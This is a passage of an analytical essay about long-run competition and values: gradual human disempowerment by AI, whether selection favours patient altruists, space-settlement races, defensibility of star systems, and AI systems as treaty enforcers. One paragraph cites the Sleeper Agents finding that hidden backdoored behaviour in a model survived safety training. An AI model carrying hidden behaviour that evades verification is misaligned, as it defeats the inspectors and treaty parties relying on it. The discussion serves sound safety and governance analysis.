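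*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that culture would go first, because people govern markets and states by the values they get from it. As evidence, it says that social media algorithms have already radicalised politics and changed election results. But when Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election, polarisation didn't change significantly, which weakens this evidence. Longer exposure, or more persuasive AI, might have larger effects.

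### Replies and resistance

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the process, such as people fighting back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Many of the workers AI threatens now are highly skilled and may be better at organising. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, and therefore considers a single worldwide slide into disempowerment unlikely.

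He is right that a smooth decline without opposition is implausible. But the textile workers lost, and differences between countries may not help, because selection acts on such differences. If Europe protects human jobs and its rivals don't, Europe may become fairer but weaker. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies could then be those whose people have the least influence. Resistance would have to succeed in all the leading countries, or in countries strong enough to ignore the rest.

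*How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents called the "A-corp", answers that humans could still vote. They could ban AI from critical industries, or let an A-corp grow only if it had a record of trustworthiness. This answer is reasonable while governments still need voters. It becomes less convincing if, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, elections continue while officials increasingly rely on AI to tell them what the law is and should be.

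Giving up direct control need not be a disaster, however. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without controlling AI systems directly. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose both meaningful influence and every realistic way of regaining it. A country that lets AI run its power grid, but could return to human operators within a year, depends on AI but is not disempowered. But if the country has closed its engineering schools and its last operators have retired, it may have lost that option without noticing.

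### The price of stopping competition

How much power it takes to stop a harmful competition depends on whether everyone dislikes the result. Carlsmith points out that rivals in an arms race would all prefer smaller arsenals, so a reliable agreement could help each of them. The same may be true of gradual disempowerment, since nearly all humans would lose by it. But an agreement offers nothing to an agent that values growth for its own sake, and some people in Bostrom's scenarios would give up leisure to have more copies of themselves. Somebody would have to stop such agents by force or prevent them from existing. Carlsmith compares this to Cronus eating his children so they couldn't overthrow him, but he still thinks the best futures probably require some such control.

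Bostrom and Assadi both warn that a world government strong enough to control competition could become a permanent tyranny. Assadi also cites Hanson's worry that a world government without competitors would perform worse over time. With the even chances used above, a world without such a government has a 25 per cent chance of lacking both of the other safeguards. Suppose competition then leads to a future worth half as much as a good one, while tyranny is worth nothing. Going without a world government loses 12.5 per cent of the future's value on average, so forming one is worthwhile only if it has less than a 12.5 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny. If a competitive future would keep 90 per cent of the value, the acceptable risk falls to 2.5 per cent. Nobody knows the value of a competitive future or the risk of tyranny well enough to decide whether a world government is worth forming,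 but showing that competition is dangerous is not enough to justify one.

Bostrom suggests that a singleton could leave most people alone and step in only when something threatened its constitution. But it would have to be able to tax or disarm the strongest competitor in the world, and whoever ran it could use that ability for other purposes. For this reason, Assadi thinks coordination between independent powers may be more promising.

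We could also wait to see whether competition is doing harm before setting up a world government, which might be impossible to undo if it proved a mistake. If a custom takes 700 years to halve a country's relative size, there is plenty of time to find out. There would be much less time if minds could copy themselves every week.

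## Whether selection favours patient values

Bostrom's scenarios of a future without leisure or consciousness assume that competition rewards agents who care about little except growth. In 2013 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that this kind of assumption is mostly wrong. In his view, selection doesn't favour selfishness among agents who can plan far ahead, and in the long run it favours those who care about the distant future. He thought such agents would mostly have fairly good values, so he expected the future to be much more altruistic than the present.

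### Christiano's argument

Suppose one person wants to fill the universe with happy people and another wants to fill it with copies of themselves. Both first have to survive, gather resources and defend what they have. If they plan well, they will behave in much the same way for a long time, so competition can't favour one over the other. Carlsmith calls this the "strategy-stealing assumption", a term he credits to Christiano. Under this assumption, agents with good values have no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever works for their rivals.

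Animals can't plan to have descendants in a thousand years, so evolution could make them multiply only by giving them desires that happen to lead to reproduction. Human organisations have a similar limitation. A company that values expansion for its own sake expands easily, while a charity that expands only to do more good later may forget the good it meant to do. Christiano thinks better planners would overcome this limitation.

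Selection also can't act on values that people fail to pass on. A foundation that wants to grow has to hire new staff, whose values gradually pull it back toward those of the general population. If people could choose their successors' values precisely, as MacAskill thinks the designers of AI systems might, selection could act on those values directly. The people who cared most about the next generation would then put the most effort into shaping it. Christiano gives the example of politics, where someone who cares about government in 100 years will use their influence to shape it, while others use theirs on this year's disputes.

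Most selfish desires are about the near future, so Christiano expects patient people's desires to resemble people's stated moral views. He thinks a mixture of humanity's long-term values, after reflection and bargaining, might produce a future ten times worse by his standards than his own values would, but probably not a thousand times worse. He admits that he based this mostly on academics and intellectuals, who may not be typical.

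Altruists might not need to outcompete others to create most of the future's value. Selfish people have little reason to create large new populations or ensure that future minds enjoy their lives. If altruists create 200 times as much value per unit of resources as other people do, they will create about two-thirds of all value with 1 per cent of the resources. But people who want something terrible could be just as efficient at producing it, so they could also do a lot of harm with a small share of resources.

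### How patient wealth grows

In a standard economic model of saving, a person's wealth grows at a yearly rate of

(r − ρ)/η

Here r is the return on investments, and ρ is the person's impatience, the rate at which they discount future well-being just because it is in the future. η measures how quickly extra spending loses its value to them as they get richer. If r is 5 per cent and η is 1, the wealth of someone with a ρ of zero grows at 5 per cent a year, and that of someone with a ρ of 2 per cent grows at 3 per cent, so the patient person gains two percentage points a year on the impatient one. If η is 2, the gain is only one point, and the patient person takes twice as long to build the same relative lead.

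| Patient person's share of their joint wealth | Years to reach it if η is 1 | Years to reach it if η is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 120 | 240 |
| 50% | 230 | 460 |
| 90% | 340 | 680 |
| 99% | 460 | 920 |

When η is 1, people in this model spend a fraction ρ of their wealth each year, so someone with a ρ of exactly zero never spends anything on what they were saving for. A patient person with a ρ of 0.1 per cent would spend a thousandth of their wealth each year and still catch up in about 242 years.

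In 1928 the mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured that the most patient households would end up owning all of a society's capital, while everyone else lived on wages. Mitra and Sorger (2013) proved this for a simple economy in which nobody can borrow, showing that the most patient household owns all the capital after some finite time.

The most patient people need not end up owning all the capital if new people keep arriving. In a model by Garleanu and Panageas, people die and everyone starts life with the same endowment whatever their preferences, so no type dominates in the long run. *Heterogeneous Patience, Population Growth, and Wealth Accumulation* (Bouché and Pakhnin, 2025) assumes that people live forever but that newcomers start with nothing. The most patient sometimes still own all the capital in this model, but public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy for capital can lead to a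 state where less patient people own some of it. For patient people to take over, then, they must live very long or have heirs who inherit both their money and their patience, and government policy must not prevent it.

### What could stop a patient fortune

If a fund has a 1 per cent chance each year of losing everything to a thief or a government, it has only about a 10 per cent chance of surviving for 230 years. The risk may also rise as the fund grows and becomes more tempting. English monasteries accumulated land for centuries, and Henry VIII's government took nearly all of it between 1536 and 1540.

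A government can also require a fund to spend. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year, so a fund earning 5 per cent would not grow. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, applies his results to the debate over such rules. In his simplest models, patient and impatient donors fund the same public good, but the patient spend nothing early on and the impatient spend nothing later. This gives the impatient a "first-mover advantage", since they can spend when they most want to and leave the patient to pay for the rest. Even so, acting on a low discount rate can be very worthwhile for a patient donor, and the relative benefit typically grows without limit as the donor's initial share of the money shrinks toward zero.

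Falling returns would also slow the growth of patient people's share of wealth. Suppose the economy grows at 3 per cent a year and r falls from 5 to 3 per cent. With an η of 1, a fund with a ρ of zero would then grow only as fast as the economy, so its share of total wealth would stay the same. It would still gain two points a year on an existing fund with a ρ of 2 per cent, but people with new fortunes could replace the impatient. Returns can't stay two points above growth forever, because a patient fund that started with 1 per cent of the world's wealth and outgrew the economy by that much each year would own everything in 230 years.

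Values can drift as well. If 2 per cent of the patient group's wealth passes each year to heirs or trustees who stop caring about the distant future, its whole advantage disappears. Rivals can also save just as much, since a family that wants only power for its own name can be as patient as any altruist. If everyone adopts a ρ of zero, and their returns and η are the same, their shares of wealth stay constant and whoever is ahead remains ahead.

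Hanson expects competition to produce many such rivals. In *Long Views Are Coming*, he notes that farmers learned to plan for a year and modern organisations manage modest plans for a few years, but that both do badly over longer periods. He thinks competition will eventually favour groups that can plan much further ahead, and would welcome this because people now neglect the future. One obstacle is that nobody holds long-term planners to account, since they may retire comfortably before a fifty-year plan goes wrong, whereas a failed five-year plan can wreck a career. Hanson also doubts that longer lives would make people patient, since even an immortal can care mainly about next week. He thinks groups with long views may fight over which direction the future should take.

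### Whether selection goes beyond patience

In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson makes the darker prediction that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. In a varied and changing world, a creature that directly wanted descendants could work out the best way to get them. Hanson thinks this applies equally to artificial and biological descendants, and that government wouldn't prevent it. If a world government decided who could reproduce, selection would favour those who were good at influencing the government.

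Christiano could reply that an altruist can also work out how to have many successors, for the sake of what those successors will eventually achieve. This works as long as altruists can keep postponing the achievement. But at some point they have to start using resources to make people happy, and they will then grow more slowly than their rivals, as Bostrom's lovers of leisure and art do. Patient altruists can therefore keep up with their rivals in a competition that ends, or in one where they can safely stop competing, but not in one where they always lose their position if they stop.

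Hanson concedes that there may be many equilibria, and that in some of them maximising reproduction might also maximise other values. He doubts that anyone could maintain the conditions for such an equilibrium for long. The only other escape he sees is for a strong government to stop evolution, but he thinks this would risk a slow decay, and that the risk isn't worth taking.

### The race to settle space

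Space is the hardest test of patient altruism because there is so much to take and it would be so hard to police. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) models colonists who spread outward from a single origin. They send "seeds" to "oases" such as stars, build up resources there and launch more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it. Colonists vary in their strategies, so if the race lasts long enough, only those with the highest average speed remain at the front.

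Average speed includes time spent waiting. A seed that flies 10 light-years at half the speed of light takes 20 years. If the colony it founds waits another 20 years before launching its own seeds, the colonists advance at a quarter of the speed of light. If it waits only 10 years, they advance at a third. But a colony that launches earlier has fewer resources to build seeds, and most seeds die on the way. If a colony launches N seeds and one in A survives on average, it founds an average of N/A new colonies. Colonists can stay at the front only if N/A is at least 1. If N/A is above 1, they can launch a little sooner or fly a little further and pull ahead. Selection therefore pushes N/A down to 1, so a colony that launches a million seeds founds, on average, one new colony.

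Tougher seeds are extremely valuable when so many are destroyed. If one seed in a trillion survives a trip through uniformly dangerous space, halving the failure rate per light-year raises that to one in a million. Colonists would therefore be willing to spend up to a million times as much on each tougher seed.

Hanson found that, once the wave of colonists settles into a steady shape, they have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep pace with the wave. They are patient only for the sake of staying in the race. They would leave large amounts of unused resources behind them, and stragglers would be too busy trying to catch up to develop what was left.

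Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) gives a less bleak account of what happens behind the frontier. He describes life a million years from now, and estimates at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. Colonists at the front still have almost no luxuries, but if some of them stop advancing, they can develop the abandoned oases and fill whole regions with life. Selection at the front discourages this only weakly, because leaving a few settlers behind puts the colonists at little disadvantage. The settlers could keep their oases because conquering even a moderately developed one would take more resources than it would yield, though long-range weapons might still destroy it.

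Most of the settled universe would eventually be far behind the front, so the choices of settlers there would matter more than how the frontier colonists live. Hanson calls the strategies of those settlers "somewhat arbitrary", since selection has done little to shape them. They could reflect good values, or any others that happened to survive the race.

He also thinks an agreement about how to settle space would have to come before colonists escape. While the Earth's region is still growing quickly, later and better-equipped expeditions can overtake anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows and enough varied colonists are far away and moving fast, nobody behind them can threaten or reward them effectively.

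### Eudaimonians and Locusts

In 2012 Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, questioned whether the race to settle space would favour bad values. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that start settling an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into homes for people with rich, happy lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would expand almost exactly as fast, because they could copy the Locusts until they had reached the farthest galaxies they could, and only then start building those homes.

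Their probes would need an extra instruction to do this. A probe that can cross space and build a factory already carries so much information that the instruction might add only one part in a billion. The machinery, fuel and shielding weigh far more than the memory, so the extra weight might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be 0.01 light-years behind. The spacing of stars and collisions with meteorites would make much more difference.

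The argument works only if the reachable universe is finite. Because space is expanding, only galaxies within some billions of light-years are reachable. Over a trillion trillion light-years, the same handicap would leave the Eudaimonians a trillion light-years behind, and the Locusts would surround them. The argument also requires that the instruction survive copying, which Shulman expects error-correcting codes to ensure, and that the Eudaimonians can defend their star systems once they stop racing.

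Suppose the two civilisations start 10 light-years apart, launch at the same moment and expand steadily through uniform space without fighting. The slower one gets everything it can reach first, which is a sphere around its home region. The size of that sphere depends heavily on the size of the handicap.

| How much slower the Eudaimonians are | Radius of the sphere they reach first |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 500 light-years |
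| One part in a million | About 5 million light-years |
| One part in a billion | About 5 billion light-years |
| One part in a trillion | About 5 trillion light-years |

The last sphere is far larger than the reachable universe, so the Eudaimonians would get almost half of everything. The first sphere is a tiny part of one galaxy. Carrying a plan for happiness would therefore put the Eudaimonians at little disadvantage, but refusing to do something that makes the Locusts faster could be ruinous. Carlsmith worries that the Locusts might gain 1 per cent in speed by burning each galaxy to reach the next one. The Eudaimonians wouldn't want to do the same, because they need something left at the end.

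Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would match their rivals' burning of resources for a while. Burning one star system early on might win thousands of others, so it would increase the total number of happy lives. As the universe filled up, there would be less left to win, and the Eudaimonians could stop burning well before the end, since burning the last galaxy would gain them nothing. This seems right if burning helps mainly at the beginning. If they had to burn every galaxy to reach the next, there would be little left to enjoy except at the edge.

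Starting late could matter far more than the weight of the instructions. If both civilisations start 10 light-years apart and expand at nearly the speed of light, and the Eudaimonians spend five years deciding what to do, their share falls from a half to about a quarter. If they spend ten, they get nothing beyond what they already hold. Rivals on the same planet start much closer together, so a much shorter delay could have the same effect. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk makes the related point that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect first. The Eudaimonians could launch immediately and decide on their exact goals later, but only if they could already build probes that would obey a message sent later.

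In a comment, Hanson agreed with the logic of Shulman's argument but said the strategy would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another commenter wondered who would pay for a project that brought its builders no personal benefit. Shulman thought it would be harder to raise money for pure replicators than for probes that promised defence, scientific information or something else people valued.

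The same commenter feared that the probes might suffer, and that running out of energy would feel to them something like starvation. Shulman answered that probes would be mostly fuel, shielding and machinery, with room for few minds compared with the vast populations that might follow. The commenter accepted that they had probably been somewhat too pessimistic. Shulman's answer is reasonable as a claim about the total amount of suffering, provided the happy populations do follow.

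It is uncertain how well the Eudaimonians could defend their resources. Shulman acknowledged that they might have to give up some long-term plans, such as saving energy for trillions of years until the universe is colder and computing is more efficient. They could still use the energy quickly on worthwhile lives before anyone took it. But if attacking is easier than defending, they might have to keep putting resources into weapons, since the Locusts wouldn't agree to a limit.

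*Space races* also points out that Hanson's settlers make short trips, so evolutionary pressure has many generations to act on them, but few on settlers who make very long trips. If seeds travel 10 light-years at a time, it takes a billion generations to go 10 billion light-years. Even a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting the instructions in each generation would then almost certainly ruin them. If a probe can fly straight to a distant galaxy, the instructions need to survive only one trip and the copying that follows in that galaxy. Long trips would therefore help any settlers keep their values, not only the Eudaimonians.

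### Fanatics and hesitant altruists

Locusts are an extreme case, but plenty of people care about the distant future and want something terrible. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses such people to attack Christiano's argument. He divides the argument into three premises and disputes all of them. The first is that people who care most about the future will have the most influence over it. The second is that their values are not much worse than Christiano's, and the third is that the future will be good if such people shape it.

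He models the spread of values with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share rises when it spreads faster than average. Suppose altruists who care about the long term start as 1 per cent of the population and everyone else is short-sighted. If the altruists always spread faster by some fixed amount, they eventually become nearly everyone. Crawford says that with a 10 per cent advantage per year they would make up 5 per cent of the population within seven years, but his equation implies about 17.

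The outcome changes if 0.2 per cent of the population are fanatics who spread faster still. In Crawford's example, short-sighted people spread at a rate of 1, altruists at 1.5 and fanatics at 1.8. His equation gives these shares:

| Time | Altruists | Fanatics | Short-sighted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 15 | 5% | 94% | Under 1% |

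The altruists look successful at first because they are gaining on the short-sighted majority. Their share of the population peaks at about a fifth and then declines, although the altruists themselves have not changed.

Crawford recognises that no real movement spreads at the same rate forever. Fanatical movements often grow quickly in a crisis and then collapse. In another of his examples, altruists always spread at 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take equal turns spreading at 2 and spread at 0.8 the rest of the time. One fanatical group is always growing faster than the altruists, but the altruists still win because each fanatical group averages only 0.92. Christiano's conclusion could still hold if fanatical movements usually collapse. However, a group that seized power during its short period of growth might not need to keep growing.

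A group's influence also depends on more than its numbers. Altruists might have more influence per person because they reason carefully and are willing to compromise, or fanatics might have more because they are willing to break rules and kill opponents. Carlsmith gives similar reasons to doubt that good agents can always copy a winning strategy. They may refuse to lie or steal, have fragile human beings to protect, or use resources to keep their values from drifting when a careless rival uses none.

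Crawford also argues that people who care about the long term may lose to people who don't. Altruists with a long view know how much is at stake, how little anyone can predict, and how often people have been wrong about morality, so they have strong reasons to avoid drastic action. A politician who thinks only about the next election has fewer reasons to hesitate, and may still change the world for centuries. Crawford's example is Donald Trump's decision to withdraw the United States from the Paris climate agreement.

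This is a serious objection to Christiano's claim about influence, but it applies more in some situations than others. Caution is a small disadvantage when it means leaving money invested for another decade, but a large one when someone else can take an irreversible step first, such as seizing power or launching probes. Selection therefore favours patience most in a stable world with secure property, where nobody is about to gain a decisive advantage.

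Even if altruists had all the influence, they could fail to give AI their values, or succeed and later realise that those values were mistaken. Crawford concludes that we have no principled way to give a precise probability that the future will be good. That seems fair, but it counts against confident pessimism as much as against Christiano's optimism.

### What would join patience to benevolence

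Patience is a willingness to wait for what one wants, whatever that is. The Habsburgs arranged marriages for centuries to enlarge their family's power. The Nazis spoke of a Reich that would last a thousand years. Both cared about the distant future but not much about the welfare of most people who would live in it.

Selection for patience could still make benevolence more common if patient people were more likely to be benevolent. Suppose 60 per cent of patient people and 30 per cent of impatient people are benevolent. If the patient eventually replace everyone else, and the mix among them doesn't change, the benevolent share will rise to 60 per cent and stop there. If the figures are reversed, it will fall to 30 per cent.

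Christiano's argument therefore also needs to assume that most of the influence among patient, capable agents belongs to those who care about other people's welfare, or who would come to care about it on reflection and act accordingly. His impression of academics and intellectuals is weak evidence for this. Moral reflection might lead more agents to care, but an agent that is already winning may refuse to reflect. A benevolent minority might also get much of what it wants by trading with other groups, and then it wouldn't need most of the influence.

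The premise must also hold when patient agents compete with each other. If a patient tyrant saves as much as a patient altruist and is also willing to steal, selection will favour the tyrant, unless theft reliably brings punishment or drives away allies. Exact copying doesn't solve this, because it preserves the tyrant's values as faithfully as the altruist's. If everyone becomes equally patient and secure at about the same time, the proportions of good and bad values at that moment could last as long as the copies do.

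## Lasting divisions of power, binding treaties and compromise

Several groups that are equally patient and equally secure could share the world indefinitely. Whether they could depends on how hard it is to take territory or resources by force. Strategists call a situation defence-dominant when these are much easier to hold than to take.

Suppose a star system is worth 100, and every 1 its owner spends on defence forces an attacker to spend 10. If the owner spends 11, an attacker must spend 110 to conquer the system, so nobody will attack just to get the resources. If every 1 spent on defence forced an attacker to spend only a half, the owner would have to spend more than 200 to protect something worth 100. In the first case, even the richest attacker would lose 10 by winning, though a rich attacker who hates the owner might accept that loss.

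Defensive advantages have always been temporary. Cannon brought down castle walls, and tanks helped end the stalemate of the trenches. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, published by Forethought, MacAskill argues that a defensive advantage could last if it still existed at technological maturity, since nobody would then invent a weapon to overcome it. Owners might sell or give away their resources, but the initial division would still largely determine who held them.

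### Dividing the stars

Nobody owns the stars yet, and the rule for dividing them could decide who has power permanently. Suppose that, of three countries, the first has 80 per cent of the world's launch capacity, the second has half of its wealth, and the third has 70 per cent of its people.

| Rule | Spacefaring country | Rich country | Populous country |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served (by launch capacity) | 80% | 10% | 10% |
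| Auction (by wealth) | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Negotiated shares, to avoid a race | 66% | 17% | 17% |
| Equal shares per person, no sales | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| Equal shares per person, sales allowed | 35% | 51% | 14% |

First-come claims favour whoever is ahead when settlement begins, and making them might take relatively little energy. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. A country that captured a thousandth of that output could collect an hour's worth in about six weeks.

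In an auction, the countries that are already rich win. The table assumes each country bids in proportion to its wealth. Dividing the proceeds equally would help the losers, but they would be exchanging a permanent asset for money.

Negotiated shares depend on what each country would get if the talks failed. In the table, a race would waste 30 per cent of the resources and divide the rest by launch capacity, giving the countries 56, 7 and 7 per cent. They agree not to race, and each gets its race share plus a third of the 30 per cent saved. Launch capacity therefore affects the shares even if nobody races. On a Forethought podcast, Parrack and Davidson discuss how America's lead in launches could shape a bargain with China.

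The last row assumes that people in the populous country sell four-fifths of their shares, and that the other two countries buy them in proportion to their wealth. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, a post on LessWrong, criticises a scenario in which people can sell their claims on space, and pre-AGI wealth turns into permanent ownership of galaxies. It compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and a few people took control.

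The post suggests banning such sales, or allocating only the space within 1,000 light-years at first and leaving the rest for later generations to divide. That region is about 0.04 per cent of the Milky Way's disc, so mistakes in the first round would matter little. A commenter objects that people could copy themselves to get more shares in later rounds. The author replies that the rules could count all of a person's copies as one person, though someone would still have to decide when a copy had changed enough to count as a different person.

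*On Owning Galaxies* doubts that today's property rights would survive the arrival of superhuman AI. Settlers with strong defences might not need a court to protect their star system, but a certificate for a galaxy nobody has reached is worth something only if everyone able to go there respects it.

### Whether star systems would be defensible

Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* (2025) that defenders would have the advantage in space warfare. The paper imagines a war between civilisations in the Milky Way and Andromeda, each of which can use all its galaxy's energy and has nothing left to invent.

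Lasers would give no warning, because nothing travels faster than their light. But Andromeda is 2.5 million light-years away, so attackers would see a target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and their beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. The attackers could hit a planet, but not a habitat that had been changing course at random. Projectiles can steer toward their targets, but at nine-tenths of the speed of light they could give defenders up to 280,000 years of warning. The defenders would only need to push the projectiles slightly off course.

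An invasion fleet would also have to slow down. Millidge, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), points out that the ships would have to carry fuel for braking and that their exhaust would point straight at the defenders, possibly for thousands of years. If braking took nine tonnes of fuel for every tonne of ship, the attackers would have to launch ten tonnes at nearly the speed of light for each tonne that arrived.

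The podcast host Rob Wiblin concludes from Millidge's argument that each galaxy would probably stay with whoever settled it first. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would get more of them from its own galaxy than by invading another. Millidge allows for attackers who care more about destroying an enemy than about the resources it takes, and for young civilisations that are still easy targets. To be safe, a civilisation would have to take its stars apart and scatter its people among billions of moving habitats, which would use energy less efficiently.

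An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, finds several errors in Millidge's physics but concludes that the main claim probably survives. Laser beams spread out as they travel, so they would do far less damage at this distance than Millidge claims, which helps the defenders. Deflecting projectiles would be harder than Millidge suggests. The critique estimates that deflecting a million-tonne projectile would take about 10²⁰ joules. But at nine-tenths of the speed of light the projectile carries about 10²⁶ joules, so the defenders would still use only about a millionth as much energy as the attackers. The critique also objects that Millidge assumes two equal sides, which real rivals rarely are, but with an advantage that large, the defenders could be much weaker and still hold out.

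The bigger problem is that these arguments are about galaxies. Neighbouring stars are much closer together, which removes much of the defenders' protection.

| Distance to the target | Age of the attackers' information when a laser hits | Most warning of a projectile at 0.9 of light speed | Width of an infrared beam from a 1,000 km mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years (the nearest star) | 8.4 years | 6 months | 100 km |
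| 50,000 light-years (half the Milky Way's width) | 100,000 years | 5,600 years | 1.2 million km |
| 2.5 million light-years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 58 million km |

A mirror that would be almost useless against Andromeda could aim its beam at a small moon near the closest star. Whoever attacks first may have the advantage in Earth orbit, where satellites follow predictable paths and a strike takes minutes. A division of whole galaxies might therefore be stable even if a division of the nearest stars, which people would settle first, was not.

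Strong defences can also protect people who harm others without conquering anyone. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that a well-defended star system could create vast numbers of suffering minds and nobody could stop it. If physics permits, someone might also trigger "vacuum decay", which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, so if one in a billion had settlers willing to do such things, there would be at least a hundred of these systems.

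### Why rivals fight when a deal would be better

Rivals who can't rely on their defences need agreements. The political scientist James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states so often fail to reach them, given that war destroys things they could have shared. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100. The stronger has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would suffer losses worth 10 whoever won. Fighting is worth 60 to the stronger state (70 − 10) and 20 to the weaker (30 − 10), so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80.

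The two sides may still fight because each conceals information about its own strength and has a reason to bluff, so they struggle to find a division both will accept. Or they may find one but not trust each other to keep it. Political scientists call this second obstacle a commitment problem, and it is particularly serious when power is shifting.

Suppose a declining state and a rising one dispute a territory that will yield 10 this year and 90 over all later years. If they fight, the winner takes all the yield from then on, and each side loses 10 by fighting. The declining state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war this year but only a 30 per cent chance next year. Fighting now is worth 70 to it (80 per cent of 100, minus 10). If it waits, its rival can expect 53 from a war next year (70 per cent of 90, minus 10) and won't settle for less, so the declining state will get at most 37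 of the later 90. Even with all of this year's 10, that comes to only 47, so it attacks. Both would have done better with a permanent 75–25 split, but the rising state can't bind itself to respect one once it is stronger.

Thucydides thought Sparta went to war because it feared the growing power of Athens. A country that expects a rival to have far better AI next year is in a similar position, and might attack the rival's data centres while it still can.

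### AI systems as treaty enforcers

Citizens can rely on contracts because the state punishes people who break them. States have sometimes created an enforcer over themselves, as the American states did when they gave military power to a federal government. But rival great powers have never trusted any institution enough to give it the weapons to control them. *Freeing Thucydides*, another post on LessWrong, suggests that they might trust an AI, because there could be strong guarantees that it would follow fixed rules indefinitely. The rising state in the example could then promise a 75–25 split and give the enforcer the weapons that the state would need to break its promise.

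Before doing so, each party would have to verify several things:

- The enforcer will do what the treaty requires, including in situations nobody has tested.
- Nobody has altered or replaced it since the last inspection.
- The other party's military and police AIs also obey the treaty.
- The other party has no hidden army, weapons factory or data centre.

The parties could train the enforcer together, inspect each other's systems, and store the enforcer's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) where neither can access them alone. These measures might not be enough, because reading a model's weights doesn't yet show how it will behave, and in Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, hidden behaviour survived standard safety training. Whoever builds the inspection tools could also sabotage them. However, an AI inspector could help protect military secrets by examining a base and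 reporting only whether the base violated the treaty.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose each party gets 50 from keeping the treaty, 100 from cheating successfully and 10 if the enforcer catches it cheating. Cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of getting caught is above about 56 per cent. A party that could expect only 40 without a treaty should sign even if there is nearly a 20 per cent chance that the other will cheat and leave it with nothing.

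The Institute for Law & AI's *Treaty-Following AI* warns that states may find the monitoring too intrusive, and that their AI agents might exploit loopholes in a treaty's text. Promises to share the benefits of AI would also need enforcing long after the treaty was signed. Timing is another problem, because faster progress makes power shift faster. If the declining state has a month to act and verification takes a year, even a good enforcer will arrive too late. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that faster progress would also raise the stakes and so push rivals to negotiate, but a commenter replies that fear of losing everything might make them fight instead.

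News of a crime would take millions of years to reach a court in another galaxy. *A nightwatchman on every probe* therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry an AI that enforces a short list of rules wherever it settles. The AI would always be stronger than the colonists, and would let them launch only probes that carried copies of it. But if every copy had the same bug, every colony would be at risk. Using many different designs would avoid this, but would make it more likely that at least one was flawed. If each of 100 designs had an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one was seriously flawed. The essay says its authors would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the AI would enforce only those few rules.

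### Threats and rash commitments

An AI that can make its owner's promises believable can also make its owner's threats believable. Leskelä points out in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that the ability to make credible commitments transforms bargaining.

Suppose two powers are dividing 100, and each can irrevocably program its AI to fight unless it gets 80. If only one does so, the other gives in and takes 20. If neither does, they split the 100 equally, and if both do, they fight and get nothing. When each must decide without knowing the other's choice, in the equilibrium where they behave alike, each commits 60 per cent of the time. They then fight 36 per cent of the time and average only 32 each, instead of the 50 they could get if neither could bind itself.

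Rivals could reduce this danger by agreeing on a shared enforcer before anyone makes such commitments. As another defence, Tobias Baumann, who researches ways to reduce future suffering, has suggested giving an AI a "surrogate goal", such as a strong dislike of some harmless event. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AI would then threaten to cause that event, and carrying out the threat would do little harm. This works only if the threatener believes the AI cares about that event.

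### Whether reflection would bring people together

A treaty can settle who controls what without making anyone use that control well. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, asks whether powerful people would come to want the same good things if they reflected for long enough. Many readers of early drafts thought that even a global dictator might do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this unlikely.

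People with very different philosophies already agree on many things, such as the value of health and freedom, and AI advisers could correct factual mistakes behind some of their other disagreements. But health and freedom are useful for almost any goal. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want can both support curing malaria. If they could design new minds, the first might create beings in constant bliss with hardly any wants, and the second might consider those beings almost worthless.

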